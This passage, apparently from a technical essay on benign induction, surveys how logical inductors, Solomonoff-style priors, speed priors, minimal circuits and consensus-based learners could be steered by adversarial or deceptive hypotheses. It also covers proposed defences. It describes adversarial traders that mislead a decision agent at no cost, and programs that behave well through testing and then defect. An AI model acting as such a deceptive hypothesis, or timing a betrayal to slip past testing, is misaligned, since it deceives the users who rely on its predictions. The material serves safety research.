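The market recovered after question 3 because the answer arrived. If it had never arrived, the honest trader would not have received the adversary's $8.17 and would have had no more influence over the next price than before. In the full algorithm, the budgeter values each trader in its worst plausible world, so an adversary that bets against a sentence the axioms never settle has some money tied up in the bet. But so does the honest trader on the other side, and the bet never pays out to either of them.

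Logical induction does constrain the prices of such sentences, because traders can still profit from inconsistencies between them. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the price of a sentence cannot converge to zero unless the axioms refute it, a result called non-dogmatism.

The proof uses a trader with $1. The trader spends 50 cents on a share of the sentence when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when the price falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price converged to zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for a total of $1. If the axioms never refute the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which it is true and every share is worth $1. The trader would therefore exploit the market, so the price cannot converge to zero. By a similar argument, the price of an unprovable sentence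 cannot converge to $1.

The minimum price is lower for more complicated sentences. A sentence's limiting price is at least *C* · 2^(−κ), where κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the sentence and *C* is a positive constant that is the same for every sentence. If κ is 100 bits, this guarantees a price of only about 10⁻³⁰ times *C*. To mislead people about such a sentence, an adversarial trader therefore has to keep its prices consistent with one another and avoid complete certainty, but the prices don't have to be accurate.

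Late answers cause a milder version of the same problem. The strongest result on bias requires feedback on each question before the next one. Suppose an inductor prices one high-stakes question a day, and each answer takes a year to arrive. The full sequence of questions does not meet this condition, but it can be divided into 365 series of one question a year, each of which does, so the average bias still converges to zero. But if the corrective trader from the earlier calculation has to wait a year for each bet to pay out, the limit of 61,440 bets corresponds to 61,440 years. The true number of bets could be far smaller, but the theory does not guarantee it.

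The condition is harder to meet if the delays keep growing. If the answer to a question on day *n* arrives on day 2*n*, the questions in a series have to fall on days such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Such a series contains only 30 questions in the first billion days.

People are most likely to rely on a prediction when the answer is slow to arrive, as in the sealed room example. This is also when adversarial traders have the least opportunity to lose money in the market.

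### Predictions that influence events

So far, the true answer has not depended on the price. But people act on predictions, and their actions can change what happens. If a trusted inductor gives a high probability to a bank failing, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it gives a low probability, they may leave their money in the bank and it may survive, so either prediction could turn out to be accurate.

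The simplest mathematical case is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is above 50 cents. The sentence is true if its price is $1 and false if its price is zero, so no trader can make money against either price, and the criterion permits both. The algorithm's search order may determine which price it finds first, or a trader with enough money may rule one of them out. An adversary that prefers one outcome could then bring it about without losing anything.

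A similar problem affects predictions about actions that nobody takes. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant describes an agent that chooses between five and ten dollars every day. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate how much it will get if it takes each option, then chooses the option with the higher estimate. It should take the ten every time.

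Garrabrant shows that for some logical inductors, the agent takes the five instead. The example works as follows:

1. One trader starts with most of the wealth and spends it on conditional contracts, which are bets that are void unless a stated condition holds.
2. On the condition that the agent takes the five, the trader bets correctly that the agent will get five dollars.
3. On the condition that the agent takes the ten, the trader bets falsely that the agent will get less than five.
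4. The other traders do not have enough money to change these prices much, so the agent takes the five.
5. The bets about taking the five turn out to be right, and the bets about taking the ten are void.

The trader loses no money and can do the same the next day. Other traders may know that taking the ten is worth ten dollars, but their bets are void too, so they never gain enough money to correct the price. This is worse than the betrayal on question 3, which cost the adversary most of its wealth. Here, the adversary can mislead the agent forever without losing money, and the market satisfies the criterion throughout.

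A commenter asked whether the problem would disappear if the algorithm funded traders to bet that each action has at least some small probability. The reply was that keeping these probabilities above zero would not make the dishonest trader lose money, because that happens only if the agent sometimes takes the ten. Another commenter said that the agent would choose correctly if the inductor gave a probability of 1 to everything already proved and always obeyed the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The agent can prove what each choice is worth in this example, but Garrabrant meant it to illustrate harder decisions, where the agent has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience.

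The example also depends on who starts with the wealth. If the algorithm listed an honest trader first, the agent could learn to take the ten. But the criterion does not favour one list over another, and someone would have to know which traders are honest to list them first.

Garrabrant's partial remedy is exploration, which means the agent takes each action at random with a small probability. Bets about taking the ten then sometimes count, so the dishonest trader loses money on them, and the agent eventually takes the ten on all but a small proportion of days. But a random action can be disastrous, and an agent that explores on 0.1 per cent of 10,000 decisions will take about ten of them. Exploration is therefore hardest to accept for high-stakes decisions, where reliable predictions would be most useful.

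Exploration can also produce misleading evidence, because an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately. Garrabrant changes the example so that the agent gets a small reward for taking the ten and a much larger one if the inductor predicts that it will take the five. When the agent explores, the inductor has already made its prediction, which does not depend on the random choice. Taking the ten therefore always looks better, and the agent learns to take it almost every time. The inductor learns to predict this, so the agent misses the larger reward.

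The other obstacle in Garrabrant's title concerns commitments. Suppose an agent knows a secret bit that a much more powerful predictor does not. Taking the ten is always worth more than taking the five, but if the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken the five had the bit been 0. The best policy is therefore to take the five when the bit is 0 and the ten when it is 1. But an agent that already knows the bit is 0 has no reason to follow this policy, because it can no longer get the large reward. It takes the ten, and because the predictor predicts this, the agent doesn't get the large reward when the bit is 1 either.

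A Bayesian agent can solve this problem by going back to its prior and choosing the policy that looked best before it learned the bit. This is called updateless decision theory. Garrabrant writes that nobody knows how to combine this theory with logical uncertainty, because a logical inductor's beliefs do not come from a prior that the agent could go back to.

This obstacle mainly concerns decision-making, but it also affects one proposed defence against a malign universal prior, which is to resolve never to do what hypothetical simulators want. Users must adopt this policy before they see a prediction and follow it even when the prediction gives them a reason to abandon it. An agent that relied on a logical inductor would need a theory of such commitments, which logical induction does not provide.

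### Whether the argument about the universal prior carries over

A theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues shows that logical induction is more closely related to the universal prior than it appears. So although logical induction does not start from that prior, it may still be exposed to any adversarial hypotheses the prior contains.

The theorem uses sentences about bits on which the axioms have no bearing, such as "the first bit is 1". For any finite string of bits σ, let *P*∞(σ) be the limiting price of the sentence that says the sequence begins with σ. Let *M*(σ) be the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives to the same beginning. Theorists call *M* the universal semimeasure. It is only a "semi" measure because some programs stop printing, so its probabilities can add up to less than 1. The theorem says that there is a positive constant *C* such that, for every string σ:

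*P*∞(σ) > *C* · *M*(σ)

The limiting prices *P*∞ dominate the universal semimeasure *M* (Solomonoff's mixture), so on any sequence their total log loss exceeds that of *M* by less than log(1/*C*) bits. No constant makes *M* dominate *P*∞. The limiting prices give a positive probability to all the axioms of arithmetic being true together. The universal semimeasure cannot do this for any encoding of the axioms as bits, for much the same reason that the computable priors in Demski's troll argument cannot.

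Domination does not imply that the limiting prices are malign if the universal prior is malign, because the theorem gives only a minimum price for each string, and a prediction depends on the ratio between strings. Suppose that *M* gives 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to a string ending in the answer that the simulated agents want, and 2⁻¹²⁰ to the same string ending in the true answer. *M* then gives the true answer a probability of about one in a million. If *C* were 2⁻²⁰, the theorem would require the limiting prices to be above 2⁻¹²⁰ and 2⁻¹⁴⁰, which would still allow the true answer to have the higher price.

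| Limiting price of the false string | Limiting price of the true string | Probability of the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹¹⁰ | 2⁻⁶⁰ | Almost 1 |
| 2⁻⁶⁰ | 2⁻¹¹⁰ | Almost 0 |

Both rows satisfy the inequality. Domination therefore does not show that a logical inductor inherits the problem, and it does not rule this out.

A more direct route is through the traders. An efficient trader can compute increasingly accurate lower bounds on *M* and buy strings priced below them. If the universal prior is malign, this trader could make money by predicting ordinary data well, then bet its winnings on the simulated agents' answer to a high-stakes question, like the adversarial trader in the simplified market. Whether it could move the price would depend on how much money the other traders had and whether they could evaluate the question.

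A market also changes the comparison of program lengths. An honest trader that bets on a single regularity need not describe the laws of physics or the location of a camera, so its program may be much shorter. But an adversary can specialise too, so the change does not clearly favour either side.

The order of the list may matter more than it does under the universal prior. If the algorithm lists programs from shortest to longest, a 128-bit program, the size of Xu's example based on the Game of Life, comes at about number 2¹²⁸ and would join the firm no earlier than about day 3 × 10³⁸. An honest program ten bits longer would join about a thousand times later. On any day when people might use the inductor, simulated agents could therefore influence it only through a trader that comes much earlier in the list, such as one that approximates *M*.

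Logical induction also differs from the universal prior in that its daily prices are computable, so agents with enough computing power could in principle calculate them and find out when a betrayal would succeed. The limiting prices are not computable, but nobody would use them to make a decision.

A commenter on *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* asked whether a dominant dishonest trader is a real danger or only a convenient worst case. The respondent said that researchers often have to assume the worst because the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely. The respondent expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, partly because of the argument that the universal prior is malign, but called the question difficult. That argument is disputed, so it gives some reason to take the dominant trader seriously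 but does not establish that a logical inductor would contain one.

### Which parts of the problem are solved

| What benign induction requires | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to certify a hypothesis as trustworthy | Met | The criterion covers every efficient trader, and honest traders need no special treatment |
| The learner can benefit from hypotheses that are good at only some questions | Met | Specialists can skip other questions, so the market learns their patterns in the limit |
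| Adversaries cannot keep misleading the learner in a recognisable way | Partly met | Corrective traders limit repeated errors if answers arrive, but the limits are very loose |
| The learner is safe on the first high-stakes question | Open | An adversary can use earlier winnings to pay for one betrayal |
| Users can tell when predictions have become reliable | Open | No computable waiting time works for all provable sentences |
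| Protection is strongest where errors do most harm | Partly met | Average bias on recognisable high-stakes questions converges to zero with good feedback, but a single error can still be disastrous |
| Predictions are reliable when answers come late or never | Partly met | Prices become consistent and avoid unjustified certainty, but they need not be accurate |
| Predictions are safe when they influence events | Open | Several prices may be accurate, and an adversary may be able to choose between them |
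| Predictions about actions that nobody takes are reliable | Open | Bets on these actions are void, and exploration may be too dangerous |
| Adversaries start with little influence | Open | Starting influence depends on the order of the list, and the domination theorem does not settle whether adversaries outweigh honest traders |

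## Changing the prior so that adversarial hypotheses lose weight

A logical inductor sets each trader's starting influence by its place in a list, and Solomonoff's mixture sets each hypothesis's starting weight by its length. Neither rule depends on whether a program is likely to act against its users. A designer could instead choose a prior that gives honest hypotheses shorter descriptions, or one that gives adversarial hypotheses longer ones.

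*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals, argues that an ordinary preference for short theories may be enough to make adversarial hypotheses lose weight. In the proposed system, a theory consists of variables with a few direct causal links between them. Adding an agent with goals takes extra bits, which lowers the theory's prior weight. It is also likely to worsen the theory's predictions, so the theory loses more weight when data arrive.

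Both penalties apply to an honest theory with a hidden agenda added. But the program that simulates Christiano's agents may be shorter than the honest theory, and the second penalty comes too late if the agents predict well until they start to mislead. Restricting theories to simple causal links might help more if it excludes programs that simulate universes. The proposal includes a call for more research on this threat.

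### Naturalized induction

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor first considers a repair that would give the honest hypothesis the advantage that simulated agents get from the anthropic update, in which they consider only data that someone feeds to an inductor. A naturalized inductor would treat itself as a computation that physical machines run. It would predict its next observation by estimating what machines that run this computation, and have received the same data so far, usually receive next.

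Taylor expects aliens to exploit this. In her scenario, they guess what data a human inductor might have received. They build inductors of the same kind and feed them those data, followed by a message that would let the aliens take over if the humans' inductor predicted it. If the aliens build enough inductors and guess well, most inductors that have received the humans' data belong to aliens.

More data may not help the humans. Suppose there are 99 alien inductors for every natural one, and the aliens' invented data are statistically like real data. Each new observation then rules out the same share of both kinds of inductor. The ratio stays at 99 to 1, so the humans' inductor gives the aliens' message a probability of about 99 per cent. If the invented data imitate real data poorly, real observations rule out the alien inductors faster and the attack weakens.

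Taylor points out that even if the humans found a way to make their inductor ignore simulations, aliens with many galaxies could still use real planets, which she calls zoos. A zoo resembles a planet where life evolves naturally. Its inhabitants build an inductor and put someone in a sealed room, as in her original example, and the aliens use tiny robots to influence what that person writes.

These attacks are informal, and they assume that aliens are willing to devote many resources to influencing strangers. Taylor does not define a naturalized inductor precisely enough to prove that it fails. But her scenario gives a good reason to doubt that the anthropic update is enough, since the aliens no longer need a shorter program if they can build more inductors.

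### Weighting inductors by their influence

People on a natural Earth can probably affect much more of the universe than people in a zoo can. Taylor therefore considers weighting each inductor according to how much its users' decisions affect.

Suppose there is one natural Earth and a million zoos. If all of them have equal weight, the natural Earth has about a millionth of the total. If they are weighted by influence instead, and the natural Earth has a billion units of influence while each zoo has one, the natural Earth has 99.9 per cent of the total.

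The inductor needs a measure of influence to make these calculations, and aliens can exploit mistakes in it. For example, they could give every zoo access to a worthless region of space that the measure counts as important. If this raises each zoo's score to a million units, the natural Earth's share falls to 0.1 per cent.

To avoid such mistakes, the designers would have to know which parts of the universe matter, such as which regions people could live in. They would normally learn this by induction, but the inductor needs the measure before it can make its first prediction. Taylor was pessimistic about solving this problem, and she reports that Christiano was too.

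A commenter replied that nobody has to write the measure by hand. If an agent has the right goals and thinks it might be on the natural Earth or in a zoo, it will act mainly as if it were on the natural Earth, because its actions matter more there. But if the agent learns its goals by observing a human teacher, aliens who can distort its predictions about the teacher can also distort its goals. The commenter acknowledged this, and another participant agreed that learning goals from a teacher only moves the problem to another level.

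### The two tiers and the cost of a point of view

This commenter divided the problem into two tiers. The first is to make the correct hypothesis about as probable as the malicious ones, and the second is to act safely while both remain credible. For the first tier, the commenter suggested letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code without adding much to their description length. Designers could perhaps also supply models of physics, or parts of the bridge rules, which connect physics to the agent's observations.

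As an invented example, suppose the honest hypothesis needs 400 bits for the laws of physics and 600 for a bridge rule that picks out one camera, while an adversarial hypothesis needs only 500 bits in total. The adversarial hypothesis then starts with 2⁵⁰⁰ times the honest one's weight, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. If the honest hypothesis can replace its bridge rule with "the place where this source code is running" for 20 bits, its length falls to 420 bits. The simulators run the same source code, so their hypothesis may become shorter too. If it shrinks to 410 bits, its advantage falls to a factor of 1,024.

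In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel develop a formal theory that could serve as a first tier. Its hypotheses describe possible states of the physical world, possible outputs of programs, and how the two relate. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe is running a program if a different output would have required a different physical state. The agent locates itself by working out which inputs the universe runs the agent's source code on.

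This doesn't work with ordinary probabilities. If the agent is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, there is no other possible output to consider, so every universe counts as running the calculation. Kosoy and Appel therefore use infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set and judges each policy by the distribution under which it does worst.

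Physicalist hypotheses need no bridge rules, so the honest hypothesis no longer loses prior weight by specifying one. Kosoy and Appel say that simulators can still attack, but their hypotheses are "not overwhelmingly likely compared to the true hypothesis." They think this should be enough for a second tier to work, in which the agent relies on agreement between credible hypotheses. That tier would be of little use against an advantage of 2⁵⁰⁰, because the agent would have to treat hypotheses with almost no weight as credible.

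Their approach also makes some treacherous turns need longer descriptions. A hypothesis about camera pixels can predict normally until every pixel turns black, then predict something entirely different. The exception takes few bits because "every pixel is black" is a simple condition. In a theory of physics, a law that changes when someone throws a towel over one particular camera needs a long description, because a camera is a complicated object.

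Kosoy and Appel argue that learning can take far longer for an agent that has to act than a count of prediction mistakes suggests. This is their reply to the objection that bridge rules do not matter because Solomonoff's mixture needs only about a kilobyte's worth of mistakes to learn even a very long one. For example, if an agent gets a reward only for entering the right password of 20 binary digits, finding it can take about a million attempts, although the password contains only 20 bits of information. They also argue that an agent based on Solomonoff's prior would need a great deal of data to learn physicalism, because the physicalist prior depends on the agent's own source code, which Solomonoff's prior does not supply.

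The theory is still incomplete, so its claim about adversarial hypotheses remains unproved. Kosoy and Appel did not prove any bounds on how well a physicalist agent learns, and they left a physicalist counterpart to Solomonoff's prior for future work. The theory also requires the agent's goals to obey what they call the monotonicity principle. Roughly, this means that a universe that runs more computations can never be worse, so the destruction of everything is always the worst possible outcome. When a reader objected that people can easily imagine worse, the reply began, "The short answer is, I don't know." In a review a year later, Kosoy reported no new problems with the theory but little progress on the old ones.

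### Penalties on running time

Designers could also reduce the weight of adversarial hypotheses by penalising slow programs. Taylor's intuition is that predicting a person in a room shouldn't require thinking about aliens, so a limit on computation might favour hypotheses about the room alone.

The best-known penalty of this kind is the speed prior. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed it partly because the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. In the version that Abram Demski describes in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?*, a program that is ℓ bits long and runs for *t* steps has a weight proportional to:

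2^(−ℓ) / *t*

Doubling the running time therefore costs the same as adding one bit to the program.

Suppose the honest program predicts the person in the room in 10²⁰ steps, while the adversarial program needs 10⁹⁰ steps because it simulates a universe. The adversarial program runs 10⁷⁰ times as long, so the speed prior penalizes it by about 233 bits more. Christiano thought the adversarial program might be 20 to 30 bits shorter, which would be far too little to offset that penalty.

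Taylor objects that the adversarial program could reason abstractly about which civilisations probably exist and what they would want the inductor to predict, instead of simulating a universe. She thinks a program that does this could be short and fast. Even if it took 1,000 times as long as the honest program, the penalty would be only about ten bits, and the adversarial program would still be ahead by 10 to 20 bits.

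A commenter doubted this, asking how an abstract reasoner could know what to output without simulating the aliens. The commenter also didn't see why "an Earth that aliens control" would ever have more weight than "an Earth that they do not control", unless many possible zoo Earths had a large combined weight. Taylor describes the abstract reasoner but doesn't construct one, so the exchange leaves the speed prior in doubt but not refuted.

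The speed prior removes one possible advantage of programs that search for answers. If the answer is *k* bits long, a program that contains it is penalized *k* bits for length, while a program that tries all 2ᵏ possibilities is penalized about *k* bits for running time, so brute-force search gains nothing. Demski argued informally that adversarial agents do not get too much weight under the speed prior, but he called his argument "very fake". A reply to *Exorcizing the Speed Prior* objected that many problems have much faster solutions than brute force. For example, a system of equations with 100 unknowns, each either 0 or 1, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers. A standard method called Gaussian elimination needs roughly a million steps, which adds a penalty of 20 bits, and its instructions are the same length however many unknowns there are. An adversarial agent that knows such methods could be short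 and fast.

Time penalties also came up in later work on getting AI systems to report what they know. *Musings on the Speed Prior* quotes a report by Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra about two systems that give the same answers in training. One looks up the answer in its own knowledge, and the other works out what a human would say. The second should need more computation, because it has to reproduce all the inferences a human would make. Christiano, Xu and Cotra find this hopeful, since a time penalty might select the first, honest system, but they claim only that suitable training data might exist.

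In *Loss bounds and time complexity for speed priors*, Filan, Leike and Hutter prove that their version of the speed prior can predict data from any source whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time. But computing the prior takes doubly exponential time. For a sequence of length *n*, the number of steps can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 10³⁰⁸ when *n* is 10. A usable inductor would have to approximate this prior, and the approximation might favour different programs.

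### Whether the smallest circuit can contain an adversary

The speed prior penalizes a billion steps of computation by only 30 bits. A stricter penalty would count each step separately, as the size of a Boolean circuit does. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates without loops, so it needs new gates every time it repeats an operation, whereas a computer program can repeat one instruction a billion times. The smallest circuit for a task therefore does as little computation as possible.

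In *Open question*, Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", his word for an agent that predicts well only while this serves its own goals. He suspected that it cannot. If an agent inside the circuit reasons about whether to predict well and concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could make the same predictions without that reasoning. The smaller circuit would also lack the reasoning that could later lead it to predict badly.

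Christiano saw two obstacles to a proof. First, terms such as "daemon" had no precise definitions. Second, the natural proof would show how to remove the agent from any circuit that contains one, but cryptography can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could find the unnecessary part, even if a smaller circuit exists. A proof would therefore have to show that the smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to build it.

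Evan Hubinger, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), argued that the answer to Christiano's question is probably yes. His argument has four steps:

1. For some collection of tasks, the smallest circuit with good average results works by learning. For example, each task might be to classify an image using a set of training examples, and the circuit trains a model on the examples and then runs it.
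2. On at least one of these tasks, the circuit's learning method produces a deceptive model.
3. Someone combines all the tasks into one large task, which begins with a random choice of one of the original tasks and then stays with it.
4. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the same circuit as before, so it also behaves deceptively in some cases.

The circuit searches for a good model in every case, but its search does not have to favour small circuits. Searching for simple programs might take less computation than searching for fast ones. If simple programs are likely to be adversarial, a circuit that searches for them has the same problem as the universal prior.

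A commenter pointed out that the last two steps work for any property of a circuit, not just deception, so the argument depends on the first two steps, which Hubinger assumes. Another commenter questioned the first step, arguing that learning takes computation, so a smallest circuit that leaves out all unnecessary work should also leave out the learning and contain the final models directly. Hubinger answered that storing a separate solution for every task takes too large a circuit when there are enough tasks. For instance, it's hard to see how a circuit could find the lowest point of many different curves and be smaller than one that uses a general method of repeatedly moving downhill. The commenter agreed that a table of answers would become too large, but still expected a combination of good shortcuts to beat learning.

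A simpler possible counterexample is a circuit that predicts an agent. Suppose it has to predict what a person will answer after thinking for *n* steps, where *n* can be any number up to 100. It could simulate all 100 steps and then select the answer after step *n*. A smaller circuit would always give the answer after step 100. If the person decides never to change an answer after step *n* on any question that might come up in training, the smaller circuit predicts perfectly in training. On other questions, the person can use the extra steps to produce a manipulative answer. This works only if the person wants to mislead the circuit's users, but the circuit doesn't have to add an agent, because it already simulates one.

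A later review under Christiano's post called Hubinger's argument a "promising framework for a negative answer". Neither counterexample rules out penalties on computation as part of a solution. Hubinger says his counterexample would fail if the circuit's own search also selected only minimal circuits, but he leaves open how to make the search do that.

### Neural networks without weight sharing

According to Taylor, Christiano also thinks neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. A network shares weights when it uses the same adjustable numbers in many places. For example, an image network may use one set of weights to look for edges everywhere in the picture.

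Weight sharing lets a neural network represent repeated computation with a short description. Running Conway's Game of Life for 1,000 steps on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells takes a billion cell updates, all by the same rule, which a network with shared weights can store once. Without sharing, training has to set the weights for each update separately, so simulating a universe carries a far larger penalty than it does under the speed prior. Taylor says that sufficiently large networks with shared weights have the same problem with the anthropic update as Solomonoff induction.

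This repair would exclude most learning methods that people use. Christiano says that almost all realistic methods strongly favour simplicity, citing weight sharing as an example, so he considers his question about minimal circuits of little importance in itself. Without weight sharing, a network would have to learn to recognise an edge separately in every part of an image. Taylor suggests looking for a version of the argument that also applies to networks with some sharing. Neither of them gives a proof or an experiment, so the idea remains untested.

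### Why a good record cannot certify a short program

Users could also keep a prior that favours short programs and test a program before relying on it. Demski and Garrabrant consider a test that repeatedly simulates the end of training and the start of real use, in the hope that a deceptive program will reveal itself. They expect this to work poorly because a program can time its error to do the most damage. Telling the program which cases matter most would not help either, since the test only works if the program can't tell the cases apart.

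A simple example shows how much testing a program may need. Users want a program that always prints 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. They can't understand the program's code, so they can only watch what it prints. A short program has less room for a hidden exception, so it seems reasonable to trust it after a long enough run of ones.

Suppose the users trust any program of length *L* that prints 1 for the first *f*(*L*) rounds, where *f* is a rule that a computer can calculate. For every such rule, there is a deceptive program that does the following:

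1. It calculates *f*(*L*).
2. It prints 1 for that many rounds.
3. It prints 0 on the next round.

The program needs a fixed number of bits for its instructions and about log₂ *L* bits to write down *L*. When *L* is 1,000, writing it down takes ten bits, so the program fits if its instructions take at most 990 bits. Bits that do nothing can fill any remaining space. For any rule *f*, the program fits once *L* is large enough, so no computable amount of testing is enough for programs of every length.

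Demski and Garrabrant express this with a version of the Busy Beaver function. BB(*L*) is the longest time that any program of length *L* takes to print its first 0, counting only programs that eventually print one. Users would have to see BB(*L*) ones to be certain that a program of length *L* is safe, and BB(*L*) grows faster than any computable function.

The average case is not much better. There are 2ᴸ programs of length *L*, so even if all but the worst one were easy to test, the average waiting time would be about:

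BB(*L*) / 2ᴸ

This average also grows faster than any computable function, because otherwise multiplying it by 2ᴸ would give a computable upper bound on BB(*L*). However, a single program can make the average large. If one of the 1,024 ten-bit programs waits a trillion rounds and the others wait none, the average is almost a billion rounds, so the result does not show that most short programs are dangerous. The result is more worrying if the users are searching for programs with good records, since an agent that deliberately waits will have one.

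Limiting running time does not avoid the problem, because a program allowed only a few steps per round can spread a long calculation over many rounds, printing 1 until the calculation finishes and then printing 0. Demski and Garrabrant note that a slightly longer program can delay the switch to 0 for much more time.

A limit on memory would at least let us compute how long a program must be tested. A program with 100 bits of memory, including its record of where it is in its instructions, can be in at most 2¹⁰⁰ states. If it receives no input and makes no random choices, it must start repeating itself within that many steps, so any 0 it will ever print must appear by then. But 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, which is far too many steps to test.

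This is the only result here that rules out a repair without assuming anything about aliens or learning methods. It applies to users who watch only one program and have no other evidence about what it will do. An inductor, by contrast, has many programs to compare, and a program that prints 0 in a given round disagrees with every program that prints 1 in that round.

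## Learners that ask when their hypotheses disagree

When one program prints 0 and the others print 1, a learner may not know which program is at fault, but it knows that at least one of them is wrong. Under a consensus rule, the learner predicts only when its credible hypotheses nearly agree, and otherwise asks someone for the answer. Demski's partial answer to benign induction was a rule of this kind.

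### Learning that knows what it knows

In 2008, Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced a precise version of the idea called KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". An adversary may choose the questions and their order. For each question, the learner either predicts the answer or outputs "I don't know" and then receives the answer. Every prediction must be within a fixed margin of a good one. The number of "I don't know" outputs must also stay below a fixed limit, however many questions arrive.

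Suppose a learner has 100 hypotheses that answer yes or no, and one of them is always right. The learner predicts when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it asks for the answer, which it receives without error, and discards every hypothesis that was wrong. The learner never discards the correct hypothesis, so every prediction is correct. Each request eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner asks at most 99 times.

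If the hypotheses split evenly each time, seven requests are enough. Adversarial hypotheses that cooperate would dissent one at a time, which produces all 99 requests. They can also choose which questions to dissent on. If one question in a thousand is urgent and the dissents come at random, the chance that at least one of the 99 requests falls on an urgent question is about one in ten. Adversarial hypotheses can make all 99 fall on urgent questions, and the learner then doesn't answer any of them, even though the good hypothesis has the right answer every time.

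This learner would have asked in round 1,001 of the earlier example, where the adversarial hypothesis had 1,024 times the honest one's weight. In the sealed room example, asking means waiting a year for the person to finish thinking, so the users avoid the manipulative message but lose the benefit of a prediction.

A learner with infinitely many hypotheses can't wait for all of them to agree. If the good hypothesis has a starting weight of *w*, the learner can ignore any group of dissenters with a combined starting weight below *w*, because the good hypothesis cannot be among them. It asks only when every possible answer has dissenters with a combined weight of at least *w*. Whatever the true answer is, the request eliminates at least that much weight. The good hypothesis always survives, so the number of requests is at most:

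(1 − *w*) / *w*

This gives 99 when *w* is 1/100, as before, and about 10³⁰ when *w* is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The learner also has to know *w*, or at least a lower bound on it.

### An imitator that asks for help

A person may brake on one occasion and steer on another in the same situation, so a single observation rarely refutes a model of that person the way it can refute a noise-free hypothesis. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) extends the consensus rule to this kind of variable behavior.

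Their learner is an imitator, which tries to act as a human demonstrator would. At each step, either the imitator or the demonstrator acts, and the world responds. The world never resets, whereas earlier theory assumed that it did, so that a learner could start over after a mistake.

The hypotheses are models that give a probability for each of the demonstrator's possible actions. They can include every program that runs in linear time, with shorter programs weighted more, so nobody has to screen out adversarial ones. The imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose. At each step, it does the following:

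1. It ranks the models by their current weight.
2. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α, and a smaller α keeps more models.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

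For example, suppose it keeps three models of a driver:

| | Brake | Steer | Carry on | Probability of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 20% | 10% | |
| Model B | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Model C | 10% | 10% | 80% | |
| Imitator using A and B | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Imitator using A, B and C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |

Model C assigns a high probability to the car carrying on, but adding the model leaves the imitator's own chance of carrying on at 10 per cent. It can only make the imitator ask more often.

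For a single high-stakes step, this guarantees that no action is more than twice as likely as it would be if the demonstrator were in charge, provided the true model of the demonstrator is among those kept. The imitator chooses any given action with at most the demonstrator's probability, and asking can add at most the same amount again.

Cohen and colleagues test the rule on an imaginary travel agency with three clients. For each recommendation, the demonstrator decides which of four features the restaurant should have. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models. A client quits when the recommendations fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times as well as the client's own.

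With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. About three steps in eight call for a recommendation, so it asked on about 4 per cent of those steps. At step 1,000 of one run, the demonstrator would have chosen a certain combination of features 22 per cent of the time, but one kept model gave it a probability of 11 per cent, so the imitator cautiously chose that combination on its own only 11 per cent of the time. None of these models has an aim, however, so the experiment tests how cautiously the imitator acts when it is ignorant, not whether it can resist an adversary.

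### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume realizability: one of the models must be exactly right about the demonstrator. Let *w* be that model's starting weight, |A| the number of possible actions, and θₜ the probability that the imitator asks at step *t*. The first theorem limits the requests:

E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/*w* + 12)

E is the expected value. Because the theorem limits the sum of the cubes, the imitator may keep asking forever, but more and more rarely. If it asked with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, the cubes would add up to about 1.2, while the expected number of requests would pass 14 in the first million steps and keep growing.

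The second theorem says that the true model stays among the kept models at every step, forever, with a probability of at least:

1 − α/*w*

Designers therefore have to estimate *w* and set α well below it. If they set α to *w*/100, the true model has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever dropping out. The limit on requests is then about 24 million · |A| / *w*⁴, so each extra bit in the true model's description multiplies the limit by 16. For the travel agency, with equal starting weights and a much smaller α, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the imitator needed fewer than 500 requests. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on the fourth power of *w* a weakness and do not know whether it can be improved.

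They suggest that watching the demonstrator for a while first would usually raise the true model's weight, because models that behave differently from the demonstrator would lose weight. They also say this fails when many models agree almost completely with the true one but each departs from it at a different step. Cooperating adversarial hypotheses would behave this way.

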